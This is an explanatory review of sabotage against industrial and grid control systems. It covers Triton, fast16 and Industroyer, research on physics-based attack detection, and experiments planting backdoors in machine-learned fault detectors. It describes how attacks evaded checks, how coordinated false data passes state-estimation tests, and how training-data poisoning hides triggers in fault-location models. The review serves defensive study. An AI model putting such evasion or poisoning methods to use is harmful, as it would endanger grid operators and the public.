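At 7:43 p.m. on 4 August, the safety system shut the plant down again. E&E News reports that the control-room engineers saw nothing unusual on their screens or on the plant floor. The main processor of the burner management system had raised a redundancy alarm. Investigators later found that the application code in the redundant processors had failed a validation check. The FBI blames bugs in Triton for the anomaly.

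Triton had already disabled one self-check, which compares the built-in software in working memory with the permanent copy. Another internal check exposed the attack, apparently because the attackers had made programming errors.

The redundant processors compared themselves with each other and measured nothing in the refinery, so this was not a plant-side check, nor a very independent one. Voting among three copies of a program can't reveal a mistake that all three share, only a difference between them. At Petro Rabigh it exposed a botched installation, but it did not test whether the controller would still have stopped the plant in an emergency.

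The refinery was running normally, so independent instruments would have correctly shown normal readings and would not have exposed Triton. They would likewise not expose a backdoored fault detector on a healthy power line.

After the August shutdown, engineers searched more widely and noticed unusual traffic from the office network to the plant's workstations. A team from Saudi Aramco, which owned 37.5% of the company, then found the Triton files. At first nobody could rule out an insider. Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues (2022) stress in *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* that this search began late. The plant called in security specialists only after repeated failures, because its usual support for the safety system had not recognised the problem as an attack.

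Idaho National Laboratory counts 41 signs of the intrusion that came before the August shutdown and rates 14 of them as easier to notice. They include unusual network traffic, oversized messages to the controllers and the dismissed alarms. The laboratory estimates that noticing them could have cut the time needed to understand the attack to less than ten days. It made this estimate in hindsight, and an analyst who already knows about the attack can pick out the important signs far more easily than someone working a shift.

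### Was Triton a logic bomb?

Triton is better described as a hidden remote control than as a logic bomb, because the attacker decided when to act. According to ICS-CERT, the implant stayed inactive until it received a specially prepared network message, and could then read or change the controller's memory, or run new code. In Stuxnet, the code itself checked for the right conditions in the plant.

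Cutting the network connection stops sabotage that depends on remote control, but it doesn't stop a logic bomb. The investigators at Petro Rabigh feared that the intruders had left time bombs that would go off when the intruders lost their connection, though none of the published accounts reports finding one.

Serious harm also required a second condition, which the attackers did not have to program. The refinery had to be in a dangerous state, either from an accident or from a second attack on the production controllers. ICS-CERT points out that a degraded safety system will not make a healthy process misbehave, because safety systems do not run the process.

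The attackers' intent is less certain than their code's capabilities. The US Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* summarises an indictment alleging that they designed Triton to let the refinery run unsafely while appearing normal. The man charged in it worked for a Russian defence research institute, and no court has tested the allegation. Sources told E&E News that the August shutdown was probably unintended and that the intruders wanted to keep their access until the right moment.

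Dragos was more cautious in December 2017. It thought attackers would more likely target a safety system to shut a plant down than to damage it, because causing physical damage takes detailed knowledge of the process. But Dragos did not have the separate files that Triton loaded onto the controller. ICS-CERT did analyse the implant and thinks the attackers probably used another program to send it commands. The published analyses do not include that program or the commands, so the intended harm is inferred from what the implant could do.

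The main facts are about as well established as any in this field. The manufacturer, several US agencies and several security firms agree that the malware existed, that it attacked safety controllers and that a fault in the malware led to a shutdown. CircleID's *Triton Cyberattack Causes Disruption to Critical Infrastructure* (2017) quotes a matching account from FireEye, a security firm the refinery hired.

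The accounts are less consistent on smaller details. E&E News reported two emergency systems tripping and part of the complex going offline, while Idaho National Laboratory reported six controllers tripping and, at one point, the whole facility stopping. The laboratory estimates that the ten-day outage lost the company about $938,000 in revenue. The company sells more than $9 billion worth of products a year, or about $1 million an hour, so either most of the complex kept running or the estimate is much too low. Jeffries and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had confidently identified the victim, although E&E News had named it three years earlier.

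### fast16: wrong answers from a working program

fast16 is an older and stranger case. It did not attack controllers, or any machinery directly. It infected Windows computers and changed the results of engineering simulations, which calculate how materials and structures behave under stress.

*fast16* (2026), by SentinelOne, the security firm that identified the malware of that name, dates the malware's main components to July and August 2005. The dates come from the files themselves, but other evidence supports them, since the code was written for Windows 2000 and XP and its central component will not run on Windows 7 or later.

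fast16 altered a simulation program as the computer loaded it into memory, so the copy on the disk stayed as it was. It looked for very specific sequences of instructions. When SentinelOne searched a large collection of software from the period for the same sequences, fewer than ten files matched two or more of them. Symantec's *Fast16*, a follow-up study, identified two commercial simulation packages as targets and found rules tailored to as many as ten builds of them. The attackers seem to have kept up with their victims' software updates for years.

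Symantec found that the tampering began only in certain full-scale runs of the infected program, once values in the simulation had met preset conditions. An engineer who checked the software with a small practice problem would have got the right answer. Testing a learned fault detector's accuracy on clean data can miss a backdoor in the same way, because the data doesn't contain the trigger.

Accounts differ on how large the errors were. SentinelOne calls them small but systematic. Antiy, a Chinese security firm, says in its critical response, *A “Psychological Warfare” to Show Off Cyber Capabilities*, that they often fell beyond the fifth or sixth significant digit. Symantec's results contradict Antiy's claim, because in the code it analysed, fast16 could reduce some outputs to a small fraction of their true values. Symantec's account is the most reliable of the three because it had identified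 the programs under attack and worked out what the altered instructions did in them.

Errors that large might have looked wrong to an expert, especially because fast16 changed some values and left related ones alone. Symantec offers one piece of indirect, anecdotal evidence that somebody noticed. The attackers appear to have added rules for an older version of the software after covering a newer one. Users may have seen odd results and gone back to the old version, leading the attackers to target it too. This inference depends on the rules having been added in sequence.

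An engineer who doubts a result will naturally repeat the calculation on another computer. SentinelOne writes that this check would otherwise have defeated the sabotage, and that fast16 was built to make the check fail. It copied itself to other Windows machines on the same network, so a second computer at the site could produce the same wrong answer and make the engineers more confident in it. Symantec adds that fast16 was designed not to leave the local network. A computer elsewhere with its own copy of the calculation software, or a physical experiment, would have been a much better check.

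The attackers anticipated the obvious check and corrupted it too. They could do so because the second computer was not independent of the first. Although the machines were separate, they shared a network and weak passwords.

No published account describes anyone at a targeted site finding fast16. Someone uploaded its main file to VirusTotal, a public scanning service, nearly ten years before SentinelOne's report. In 2026 only one of the service's antivirus engines flagged it, with limited confidence. The name had also appeared in 2017 in a leaked list, written for US National Security Agency (NSA) operators, of drivers they might find on a target's computer. The instruction for fast16 was to carry on because there was nothing to see.

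SentinelOne came across the file while researching when sophisticated malware first included Lua, a small scripting language. Its analysts searched old samples for traces of Lua, and one unremarkable file contained the name of the driver from the leak. They made this connection about 21 years after the attackers had built the code, and no check on a calculation helped them make it.

Two firms have analysed the fast16 code in detail, but there is no public evidence about who ran it, which sites it reached or whether it misled anyone. How far it predates Stuxnet is also disputed. SentinelOne says at least five years. Antiy agrees that fast16 came first but objects that SentinelOne counted back from 2010, when the public learned of Stuxnet, rather than from when Stuxnet began. Antiy is right, because the early version of Stuxnet dates from 2007 at the latest, which makes the known gap nearer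 two years. Antiy also claims that the timing of SentinelOne's report served American psychological warfare, but that is a judgement about motives and has no bearing on the code.

### Industroyer, Havex and the 2026 warning

Industroyer is the recorded attack most relevant to grid protection. The FBI says it caused a blackout in Ukraine in 2016, and E&E News reports that it disabled a major substation north of Kyiv late that year. Jeffries and colleagues describe it as a modular set of tools written for the electricity industry's systems and protocols. Analysts have also said that it activated at a set time and had a component aimed at protective relays, though the short accounts by the FBI and by Jeffries and colleagues mention neither feature.

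The blackout made it obvious that something had gone wrong. An attack of this kind needs concealment only until it starts. Sabotage that makes a relay ignore faults can stay hidden much longer, and when a fault exposes it, the failure may look like an ordinary misoperation.

Hidden code can also reach a utility through its suppliers. A second indictment in the Department of Justice announcement alleges that, between 2012 and 2014, officers of Russia's security service broke into the networks of companies that made control-system equipment and software. The officers allegedly hid malware called Havex in legitimate updates, which customers then installed. This and other methods put malware on more than 17,000 devices, including controllers that power companies used.

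The FBI calls Havex non-disruptive and says it let the intruders return later for espionage, so it was not sabotage. But a poisoned fault detector could arrive by the same route.

On 19 August 2026, five US agencies published a warning about attacks on Siemens controllers (NSA, 2026). *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, 2026) describes attackers who search the internet for exposed controllers in American factories, utilities and other sites. They use AI to write scripts that look like legitimate monitoring tools and can read and change a controller's memory and program. The agencies say AI greatly reduces the skill and time needed to make such tools.

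The advisory reports no hidden trigger or time delay. It says the attackers have written data to controllers, possibly to test what they can do, though the agencies think they are probably preparing for later disruption. It names no damaged plant. The advisory is therefore evidence that people are trying to get into controllers, not a case of triggered sabotage.

The agencies recommend looking for unexpected connections, activity outside working hours and changes to controllers that no work order explains. They also tell owners to compare each controller's built-in software with a trusted copy. Their warning signs include no physical measurements, which is reasonable when intruders have not yet changed how a plant runs.

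### The cases nobody found

Triton became known because a bug in the implant made the safety controller's redundant processors disagree. An implant without that bug might still be in place and unreported, so the case does not show that redundant processors generally catch implants in safety controllers.

Suppose attackers put similar implants in 20 plants, and two of the implants contain a bug that trips the safety system. If investigators find only those two, redundant processors will have exposed every known case but missed 90% of the implants. From the known cases alone, investigators couldn't tell whether the other 18 existed.

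The first shutdown at Petro Rabigh is evidence that such cases can go unrecognized. For two months, the official explanation was a mechanical fault. If the attackers had fixed their bug or given up after June, that explanation would probably have stood, and Triton might never have become public. Other plants' maintenance records could contain similar entries, but nobody knows how many, and there may be none.

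Secrecy keeps more cases out of the public record. Dragos says it never wants to be the first to reveal a new industrial threat publicly, because it prefers to give operators time to respond. FireEye's first public account of Triton did not name the refinery. A financial news outlet in Saudi Arabia reported in August 2017 that the company had resolved a brief outage. If a victim finds sabotage and tells only its insurer and its government, outside researchers have almost nothing to study.

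Both fast16 and the early version of Stuxnet sat unrecognised in public malware collections for years. SentinelOne suspects that other important tools may still be there because nobody has the context to understand them. In July 2026 it turned its fast16 investigation into a test of whether AI models can do a long malware analysis on their own. If they can, searching old files will take much less work, and the list of known cases may grow quickly.

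The known cases include only sabotage that was discovered, so nobody can use them to estimate what share of hidden sabotage a given check catches. But a single case is enough to show that a check can fail. Specialists from the manufacturer examined a Triconex controller soon after an attack on it and found nothing unusual. fast16 likewise shows that attackers can plan for someone repeating a calculation, whether or not anyone ever did.

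Successes are harder to generalise from, partly because attackers also learn from them. According to the FBI, the people behind Triton got back into a file server after the August shutdown to find out how the refinery had responded. By 2018 they would have known which fault had exposed them. That year, the Department of Justice alleges, they researched similar refineries in the United States and tried to break into the company that owned them.

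None of these cases involves a machine-learned model, but that is little evidence that learned fault detectors would be safe. Very few are in service with any authority over a breaker, so there would be few recorded cases even if they were easy to poison.

### The cases compared

| Case | Target | Condition for acting | Concealment | What exposed it | How sure is the record? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
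| Triton, 2017 | Safety controllers at a Saudi refinery | A message from the attacker. Serious harm also needed a dangerous state in the plant | It stayed in working memory and disabled one self-check | Redundant processors failed a comparison. Engineers had blamed an earlier shutdown on a mechanical fault | Strong on the malware and the shutdowns, weaker on the intended harm |
| fast16, built about 2005 | Engineering simulation software, not controllers | Certain full-scale runs that met preset conditions | It altered programs only in memory and spread to other computers on the site | Researchers searching old malware samples, about 21 years later | Strong on the code. No public evidence of victims or damage |
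| Industroyer, 2016 | Ukraine's power grid | A set time, according to analysts | Needed only until the attack began | The blackout made the attack visible | Strong on the blackout. The short official accounts do not cover the timer or the relay component |
| Activity against Siemens controllers, 2026 | Exposed controllers at US sites | None reported | Scripts that look like monitoring tools | The advisory does not say how the agencies found it | Five agencies agree on the activity. They infer its purpose |

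## Trials of checks on the physical process

Researchers can attack a plant themselves and count the attacks that a check on the plant misses. This gives a detection rate, which recorded cases cannot. Much of this work has used one small water treatment plant in Singapore. Recent work on power grids relies heavily on simulation.

### Comparing readings with the physics

If a tank's inlet is open and its outlet is shut, the level must rise. The level changes at a rate equal to the inflow minus the outflow, divided by the area of the tank's base. The residual, the difference between the predicted level and the sensor reading, is rarely zero even in normal operation, because sensors are imprecise and models are simplified.

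The simplest test raises an alarm when a single residual exceeds a limit, so it ignores a modest error that goes on for hours. A running-sum test, known to engineers as CUSUM, adds the errors up:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + |r(t)| − b)

Here r(t) is the residual at time t, and b is an allowance for ordinary error, set above the average size of the residual in normal operation. When S exceeds a chosen limit, the test raises an alarm and resets S to zero. In normal operation, b is larger than most of the residuals, so S keeps falling back towards zero.

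Suppose a tank gains 6 litres a minute while its sensor keeps reporting the same level. Each minute the model predicts a gain of 6 litres from the last reported level, but the sensor reports no gain, so the residual is 6. With b = 1, S starts at 0 and grows by 5 a minute. If the limit is 20, S reaches it in the fourth minute and exceeds it in the fifth, which raises the alarm. By then the tank holds 30 litres more than the display shows. A single-reading test with a limit of 10 litres would never raise an alarm, because the residual stays at 6.

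*Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) compared the two tests on SWaT (Secure Water Treatment), a room-sized plant that purifies water in six stages. In one stage, a controller doses the water with acid to keep its pH near 7. When the researchers falsified the pH reading, both tests detected it. They then kept the acid pump running after the controller had ordered it off, while the pump reported that it had stopped. Only the running-sum test detected this attack. Both tests had the same false-alarm probability, 1%, so a more sensitive setting does not explain the difference.

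The running-sum test also caught every one of several random attacks, but those attacks took no account of the detector, and a capable attacker would study it first. Urbina and colleagues therefore assumed an attacker who knows the model and the limit and always avoids an alarm. The detection rate against such an attacker is zero by definition, so they measured how much harm the attacker could do for a given average time between false alarms.

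By that measure, more detailed models delayed an undetected attacker, but no model stopped one indefinitely. Water with a pH below 5 damages the plant's filters. The attacker needed more than five minutes to push the pH that low with the most detailed model in place, compared with less than three minutes with simpler models.

In a second trial, on a tank, the single-reading test allowed a spill unless the researchers set it so tightly that false alarms became frequent. The running-sum test could prevent a spill with one false alarm every 170 minutes, or eight or nine a day from a single tank. That rate is a rough estimate, because it is based on about three false alarms in eight hours of normal running.

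Urbina and colleagues also recorded network traffic at a working American water utility with more than 100 controllers. They couldn't attack it, but the data gave them more realistic false-alarm rates than a laboratory plant could. The running sum again did better, and models that combined related signals outperformed models of single signals. However, 91.5% of the utility's signals were constant and only 3.2% varied continuously. A physical model has little to predict in a signal that never changes, and the trip output of a protective relay stays constant for nearly the whole year.

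Their last trial simulated the control that keeps a power grid at 60 hertz. The attacker had taken over the equipment that carries out the commands, and the detector received only the true frequency and the controller's original commands. When the controller responded only to the present error, the attacker could hold the frequency away from 60 hertz without triggering an alarm. When it also corrected for accumulated past error, the frequency returned to 60 hertz after a temporary deviation. The choice of controller therefore mattered as well as the choice of test. Correcting for past error isn't a complete solution, because even a brief deviation of more than half a hertz can damage equipment, and several such controllers in parallel can make a grid unstable.

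A residual test checks only whether the readings agree with the commands, so it can miss commands that are themselves harmful. If a sabotaged controller issues commands that overfill a tank, and the detector receives the true commands and the true level, the model predicts the rise correctly and the residual stays near zero. Urbina and colleagues also acknowledge that the method can fail completely against an attacker who controls all the sensors and actuators.

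### Rules for a water plant

Engineers can also write down rules that must always hold in a plant, called "invariants". For example, if an inlet valve is open, the flow meter behind it should show a flow.

Some rules check a decision as well as a reading. One rule at SWaT required a pump to be off whenever the pressure across a filter exceeded a limit. In a 2017 trial, attackers took control of the pump and raised the pressure to a dangerous level, and the rule triggered an alarm immediately. The pressure reading was correct, but the pump was in the wrong state for that reading. Of the checks in this section, this kind of rule comes closest to testing judgement. However, whoever writes the rule has to know the right decision in advance, and a rule that specifies when a breaker must open is more or less an ordinary relay.

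That trial was part of a contest. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest* (Adepu and Mathur, 2018) reports on two contests in which teams from universities and industry attacked SWaT while several defences monitored it. *Gamifying Education and Research on ICS Security* (2017) explains that the organisers wanted to give designers of defences feedback from human attackers with a wider range of ideas. The teams received technical details of the plant a month ahead, along with published papers on the defences.

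| Contest | Where the rules ran | Attacks detected | Main reasons for misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | Inside the plant's controllers | 10 of 18 | Six attacks did not disturb the process while the researchers were watching. No rule covered the other two |
| 2017 | Inside the plant's controllers | 21 of 31 | Three attacks changed only stored data, and several left the controllers with out-of-date readings |
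| 2017 | At the historian, the database that stores the plant's readings | 24 of 31 | Out-of-date readings again |

The raw detection rates slightly understate how well the rules performed. In 2016 some teams blanked the operators' screens or cut off their data without affecting the water, and a check on the physical process cannot detect an attack that does not change that process. Such an attack can still do harm later, because operators who cannot see the plant may not notice the next problem.

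In other ways the contests were easier than real sabotage. Each team had two or three hours to carry out its attacks, and the organisers supplied a list of targets. Adepu and Mathur also designed the rules they were evaluating, although the attackers were independent. The two researchers added rules after the first contest, which may explain part of the improvement in 2017.

The historian version used the same rules as the version in the controllers. It caught three more attacks, all on the historian's own data, but otherwise had little independence because its readings still came through the controllers. Most of the attacks that both versions missed interfered with the link between sensors and a controller for a few seconds. The controller kept the last values it had received, and those values passed the checks in both versions. Adepu and Mathur think a longer interruption would probably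 have raised an alarm. In Stuxnet's valve attack, rules inside the controller would have tested only the replayed 21 seconds of readings.

One way to make a check more independent is to have one controller check another. *Distributed Detection of Single-Stage Multipoint Cyber Attacks in a Water Treatment Plant* (2016) describes an earlier trial at SWaT in which the attacks compromised several points within one stage, so that the false values could be consistent with one another. A controller in the neighbouring stage could still detect such attacks from the flow of water between the stages, because water that leaves one stage has to arrive in the next.

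Writing the rules is harder than it looks. *Using Process Invariants to Detect Cyber Attacks on a Water Treatment System* (Adepu and Mathur, 2016) tested a single rule against three types of attack, and even this simple experiment pointed to difficulties in an operating plant. *A Systematic Framework to Generate Invariants* (Feng, 2019) extracted rules automatically from data recorded every second for several days at SWaT and a water distribution plant, and kept only relationships that had held without exception. This saves labour, but the rules depend on trustworthy recordings, as a learned fault detector does.

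### A random signal to expose replay

Replay is hard to catch with a residual test when a plant runs steadily, because yesterday's readings have the same average and the same kind of noise as today's and so still fit a physical model. Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli analysed the problem in 2009. An abstract of their work in the *TRUST Security Seminar*, a series at the University of California research institute CITRIS, compares it to intruders who record a security camera's video and play it back while they work. The attacker doesn't need to understand the plant, only to know that it should be in a steady state.

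Their solution is to add a small random variation to the controller's commands, so that today's readings can be told apart from yesterday's. A heater that would have received a steady order for 50 kilowatts might get 50.4, then 49.7, then 50.1. The temperature responds slightly to each change. The detector uses today's random sequence to predict that response, so a replayed recording, which reflects an older sequence, produces larger residuals than genuine readings do.

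The extra signal disturbs the process it protects. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2018), in *An On-line Design of Physical Watermarks*, calculated the signal that gives the best trade-off between detecting replay and controlling the plant. They also gave a procedure for approaching that signal when the plant's parameters are unknown, and illustrated it with numerical examples. *Delay-Induced Watermarking for Detection of Replay Attacks in Linear Systems* (2024) instead varies the timing of the controller's feedback at random, and evaluates this method by how often it detects replay and how much it degrades control.

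The added signal tests whether the readings are current, not whether the commands were sensible. Mo and Sinopoli's scheme was built to detect simple replays of recorded readings, so its success against them is little evidence that it would detect an attacker who understands how the plant responds. *Revisiting a Watermark Based Detection Scheme to Handle Cyber Physical Attacks*, by Rubio-Hernán, De Cicco and García-Alfaro, re-examined how secure the scheme is.

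The check also needs a controller that constantly gives commands. The valves in Stuxnet's first attack belonged to a protection system, which rarely moves them in normal operation, so there was no steady stream of commands to vary. A protective relay on a quiet line has the same problem, because a small random variation in "do not trip" has no physical meaning.

Replay can also show up in network traffic. Hoque, Sharif and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids*, tested a detector on real traffic from grid control equipment. The detector used only message headers and timing. It caught 87% of the two-minute windows that contained replay, but only 11% of those in which someone had changed a reported value, because the false value was in the body of the message. About 2.4% of normal windows raised a false alarm, or roughly six per eight-hour shift,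 and the researchers warn that operators could tire of alarms at that rate.

### Separate sensors and measurements of the controller

All these checks work better if the readings bypass the suspect controller. SWaT had a monitor, separate from the rules in the controllers, with direct access to the sensors, so out-of-date values in a controller's memory would not affect it. It would still be wrong if a sensor were wrong, because it shares the controllers' sensors. A second sensor on the same pipe removes that dependence too, but costs money to buy and maintain. Both arrangements test readings and can show that a machine has not carried out a command, but they cannot show that the command was a mistake.

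Another approach is to measure the controller's power consumption and electromagnetic emissions, which vary with the instructions its processor runs. An engineer can record both while the controller runs a program known to be clean, then look for deviations later. Urbina and colleagues note that physics-based detection methods can extend from the process to the devices that control it. These measurements test whether the controller is running the same program as before, but not whether the readings are true or the decisions are right.

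Monitoring a controller's power consumption could in principle find a logic bomb before it goes off, because a program that keeps checking for its trigger runs extra instructions in every cycle. The method looks less promising for a backdoored neural network. A clean network and a poisoned one of the same design carry out the same sequence of multiplications and additions, with different numbers. Any difference in power consumption would come from those numbers, and the utility would need a clean copy of the model for comparison.

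### How a grid checks its own measurements

Grid operators were checking measurements against physics long before anyone worried about sabotage. A control centre receives readings of voltages and power flows from across the network, all of them slightly wrong. State estimation is the calculation that finds the voltage and phase angle at every bus that best fit all the readings together. (The phase angle is how far one bus's alternating voltage runs ahead of or behind another's, and differences in angle largely determine how power flows.)

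The calculation can catch errors because there are more readings than unknowns. In the larger of the two grids that Hoque and colleagues simulated, 700 readings determined 235 unknowns. Suppose one line brings 100 megawatts into a substation and two others carry 60 and 40 away. If the meter on the 40-megawatt line reads 20, the readings don't balance, and no choice of voltages and angles will fit them all.

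Bad-data detection turns this into a test. The software takes the residual of each reading, divides it by that meter's typical error, squares the result and adds up the squares:

J = Σ (measured value − estimated value)² / (typical error)²

The software flags the data if J exceeds a limit that ordinary noise would rarely reach. A second test checks each reading for an unusually large residual.

Both tests work well on broken meters and crude falsification, but they miss false readings that agree with one another. If the false values together describe a grid that could exist, the software fits that grid to the readings as well as before, and J doesn't change. Yao Liu, Peng Ning and Michael Reiter set this out formally, and researchers now treat it as a classical result. In one simulation by Hoque and colleagues, coordinated false data moved the estimated angle at one bus by 4 degrees. J was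 43.6 both before and after, and neither test flagged the data. The result was similar on the larger grid, where J stayed at 417, below the limit of 539.

An attacker needs detailed knowledge of the grid to make the readings agree. Hoque and colleagues found that attackers with partial knowledge were the easiest to detect, because they changed a lot of data and got the relationships wrong. Utilities can verify selected voltages and angles with separate, precisely timed instruments, or protect some of their meters with encryption. Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor (2025) point out in *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* that such upgrades are expensive.

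### Newer tests for coordinated false data

Software alone can narrow the blind spot. Hoque and colleagues added two tests to the standard ones. A time-based test predicts the next estimate from recent ones and keeps a running sum of the errors. It catches sudden changes almost as soon as they begin, but it adapts to gradual ones and so can miss them. A pattern-based test learns which combinations of voltages and angles occur in normal operation. It can catch a false state that satisfies every equation of the grid but that the usual pattern of demand never produces.

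Liu, Wu and Liu (2026), in *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks*, studied false data from three kinds of neural network, all trained on past measurements. Real measurements are noisy, but these networks tend to smooth out the noise, so their false data fits the grid's equations too well. The standard test flags J only when it is too large, so Liu, Wu and Liu added a lower limit. Checking it takes less than a microsecond once the software has calculated J.

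| Simulated trial | False data | Test | Detected | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hoque and colleagues, 14 buses | Crude | Classifier trained on residuals | 99% | 6% |
| Hoque and colleagues, 14 buses | Coordinated | Classifier trained on residuals | 7% | 6% |
| Hoque and colleagues, 118 buses | Coordinated, at the slowest rate of change tried | Time-based | 14% | 6.7% |
| Hoque and colleagues, 118 buses | Coordinated, at the slowest rate of change tried | Pattern-based | 48% | 1.1% |
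| Liu and colleagues, 14 and 118 buses | Generated by neural networks | Standard upper limit on J | 1–5% | About 4.5% |
| Liu and colleagues, 14 and 118 buses | Generated by neural networks | Upper and lower limits on J | 89–99% | About 4% |

The false-alarm rates for the time-based and pattern-based tests are per run of 40 time steps, while those from Liu, Wu and Liu are per set of readings, so the two groups are not directly comparable. If a control centre ran its estimator every five minutes, a 4% rate per set would mean about 12 false alarms a day.

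Liu and colleagues' high detection rates in the last row also apply only to attackers who do not adapt to the new test. When the researchers changed the statistical form of the meter noise in one set of trials, detection fell from nearly 100% to between 70% and 88%. A classifier trained on labelled examples of the attack stayed near 99%, but a utility would rarely have such examples.

Detection can also get harder as the grid grows. The pattern-based test caught all 50 of the slowest trials on the 14-bus grid, but only about half on 118 buses. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Physically Consistent Null Space Alignment*, found a similar problem with two kinds of learned detector in trials with small coordinated errors. Both did well on a 14-bus grid, but on larger ones they had trouble locating the attack period and raised false alarms after it had ended. Their own method, which preserves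 the physical relationships between readings when it processes the data, worked on grids of up to 118 buses. Once meter noise reached about 1% of the reference value, no method they tried was reliable. Real transmission grids can have thousands of buses, so good results on 14 are weak evidence about them.

Chen and colleagues took an approach closer to Mo and Sinopoli's, in which the defender keeps changing something the attacker needs to know. They studied false data that passes the standard test and has also been adjusted to fool a neural-network detector. In their simulations, a changing pool of neural networks detected this data with up to 94.2% accuracy. Accuracy rose above 99% when they also used devices on the power lines to change the lines' reactance, the part of the impedance that governs most of the power flow. This changes the equations the false data must satisfy. It also moves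 power away from the cheapest routes, but the added cost was small in the simulations.

A detector's score can depend as much on how researchers divide their data as on the method. On recordings of attacks against grid equipment, a detector built by Hoque and colleagues scored 0.96 out of 1 when they mixed all the recordings before splitting them into training and test data. Its average score fell to 0.88 when they trained it on earlier data and tested it on later data, as a utility would have to. Even 0.88 may be too high, because each type of attack came from a separate recording session and the detector could have learned to recognise the session rather than the attack.

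State estimation and its newer tests are designed to check readings, not to judge whether a relay should trip. They are also too slow for that, because control centres typically receive new readings every few seconds and a fault can start and end between two sets. J wouldn't reveal a backdoored detector that ignored a fault either, because accurate meters would still give consistent readings.

### What to do with an alarm

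Detection is only useful if a person or a machine responds well to it, and Urbina and colleagues call responding well one of the biggest challenges for future work. In earlier research, some of the same team had a controller ignore its sensors when it detected false readings and work from its own estimate of the plant's state instead. They cared less about how often false alarms occurred than about whether one could drive the plant into a dangerous condition.

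On a power line, both kinds of response have drawbacks. If a check can open the breaker by itself, each of its false alarms can cause an outage. If it only alerts staff, they will not act in time to clear the fault that set it off, though by investigating promptly they could still remove a bad detector before the next fault.

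## Experiments with backdoored grid fault detectors

Researchers have planted backdoors in models that detect or locate faults on a power grid, and the backdoors worked, but the grids and faults were simulated. No published experiment appears to have tested a backdoored fault detector on recorded faults or in a working relay.

There is little research on backdoored grid fault detectors. Agah, Mohammadi and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning*, reviewed attacks on learned models in power systems and found far more studies of altering a finished model's inputs than of corrupting its training, known as poisoning. They attribute this to an assumption that training is secure. They also found that poisoning studies were less likely to propose a defence.

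### Wrong locations on a 68-bus grid

In the early study, Bai and colleagues used 1,642 simulated cases covering normal operation and four kinds of short circuit at 86 locations. They trained the model on 80% of the cases and tested it on the rest, about 328. This is a small dataset for a model with 87 possible answers, because each answer has an average of 15 training cases and fewer than four test cases.

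The backdoor was meant to make the model output one chosen location whenever the trigger was present, regardless of where the fault was. Bai and colleagues tested it on three types of model. With 10% of the training data poisoned, or about 130 cases, average attack success exceeded 98.4% in all three, but the loss of accuracy on clean data varied much more.

| Model | Fall in clean accuracy (percentage points) | Extra wrong answers in a test of 328 cases |
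| --- | --- | --- |
| Fully connected neural network | 0.04 | Almost none |
| Convolutional neural network, which looks for local patterns | 1.81 | About 6 |
| Support vector machine, an older method that draws boundaries between classes | 9.31 | About 31 |

Bai and colleagues attribute the large fall in the last row to that model generalising poorly. A buyer might notice 31 extra errors, but only by comparing the model with a clean version, which a buyer would not normally have. A buyer could easily put six extra errors down to chance.

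The backdoor attack succeeded mostly because of the poisoning. In the conference version of their paper, Bai and colleagues also attacked the fully connected network by altering its inputs at run time, using equally strong changes and full knowledge of the model's parameters. That attack succeeded only 5.31% of the time.

The conference version covers only the steady state, so it leaves out the rapid changes in the first moments of a fault, when a relay has to decide whether to trip. The model is closer to a control-room tool for identifying which line has failed than to a relay.

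### Missed faults on a 123-bus feeder

Jean and Kuniyilh studied a backdoor that hides faults. They simulated a standard test network, a 4.16-kilovolt distribution feeder with 123 buses. Their model compares a snapshot of the feeder with written descriptions of possible conditions and chooses the closest match. The trigger was meant to make the model choose "no fault".

On clean data, the model's accuracy was 0.84 with the backdoor and 0.87 without it. Jean and Kuniyilh describe the attack as successful when 10% of the training data was poisoned, and more successful with larger shares. They measured success by how much the model's scores fell on triggered faults, so they give no single attack success rate to compare with Bai and colleagues' 98.4%.

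The faults in these experiments are voltages that are too high or too low, not short circuits. If the model misses a voltage problem, an ordinary voltmeter can still show it for as long as it lasts, whereas a short circuit may do its damage before anyone can look at a meter.

The clean model was also wrong on 13 of every 100 inputs, far too many for a device that opens breakers. A three-point loss of accuracy is easier to overlook in a model that already makes so many mistakes. It would stand out in a very accurate detector, but a backdoor can reduce accuracy by much less than that, as it did in Bai and colleagues' fully connected network.

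The two studies also differ in whether an audit of the training labels could expose the poisoning. Bai and colleagues changed the labels on the poisoned cases, so an auditor who reran the simulations would find faults labelled with the wrong line. Jean and Kuniyilh altered only the measurements and left the labels correct, so checking the labels would not reveal the changes.

### What each wrong answer would cause

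If a detector misses a fault, the fault keeps drawing current until another device clears it. Backup protection is usually slower, which gives the current more time to damage equipment or start a fire, and it may disconnect more customers. *Unmasking Covert Intrusions* (2024), a study of attacks that hide faults from differential relays, quotes an example from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in which someone tampers with the settings of protective relays and then physically attacks the power lines. The failure then spreads further across the grid than it should.

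That example also addresses a timing problem. An attacker cannot control when lightning strikes, so one who needed a fault and the trigger to coincide would have to cause the fault or keep the trigger present until one occurred.

A false alarm needs no fault, so an attacker who controlled the trigger could choose when to make the detector open the breakers on a healthy line. *A hybrid physical and co simulation modern adaptive power protection testbed* (2024) lists loss of power and economic damage as the consequences of unnecessary trips. How bad these are depends on the line. Most operators run their grids so that losing any one component does not cause a wider failure, and a single false trip on a transmission line may cut off nobody. Several at once could be much more serious. On a distribution line with only one source of supply, everyone beyond the breaker loses power immediately. In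 either case, engineers have a reason to investigate that day, because no fault explains the open breaker.

The harm from a wrong fault location depends on who or what uses it. *Machine-learned Adversarial Attacks against Fault Prediction Systems in Smart Electrical Grids* (2023) describes a hypothetical case in which repair crews go to zone 3 when the fault is in zone 2. Customers wait longer for their power, but the crews will probably discover the mistake. If the location instead determines which breakers open, an error could trip a healthy line and leave the damaged one connected.

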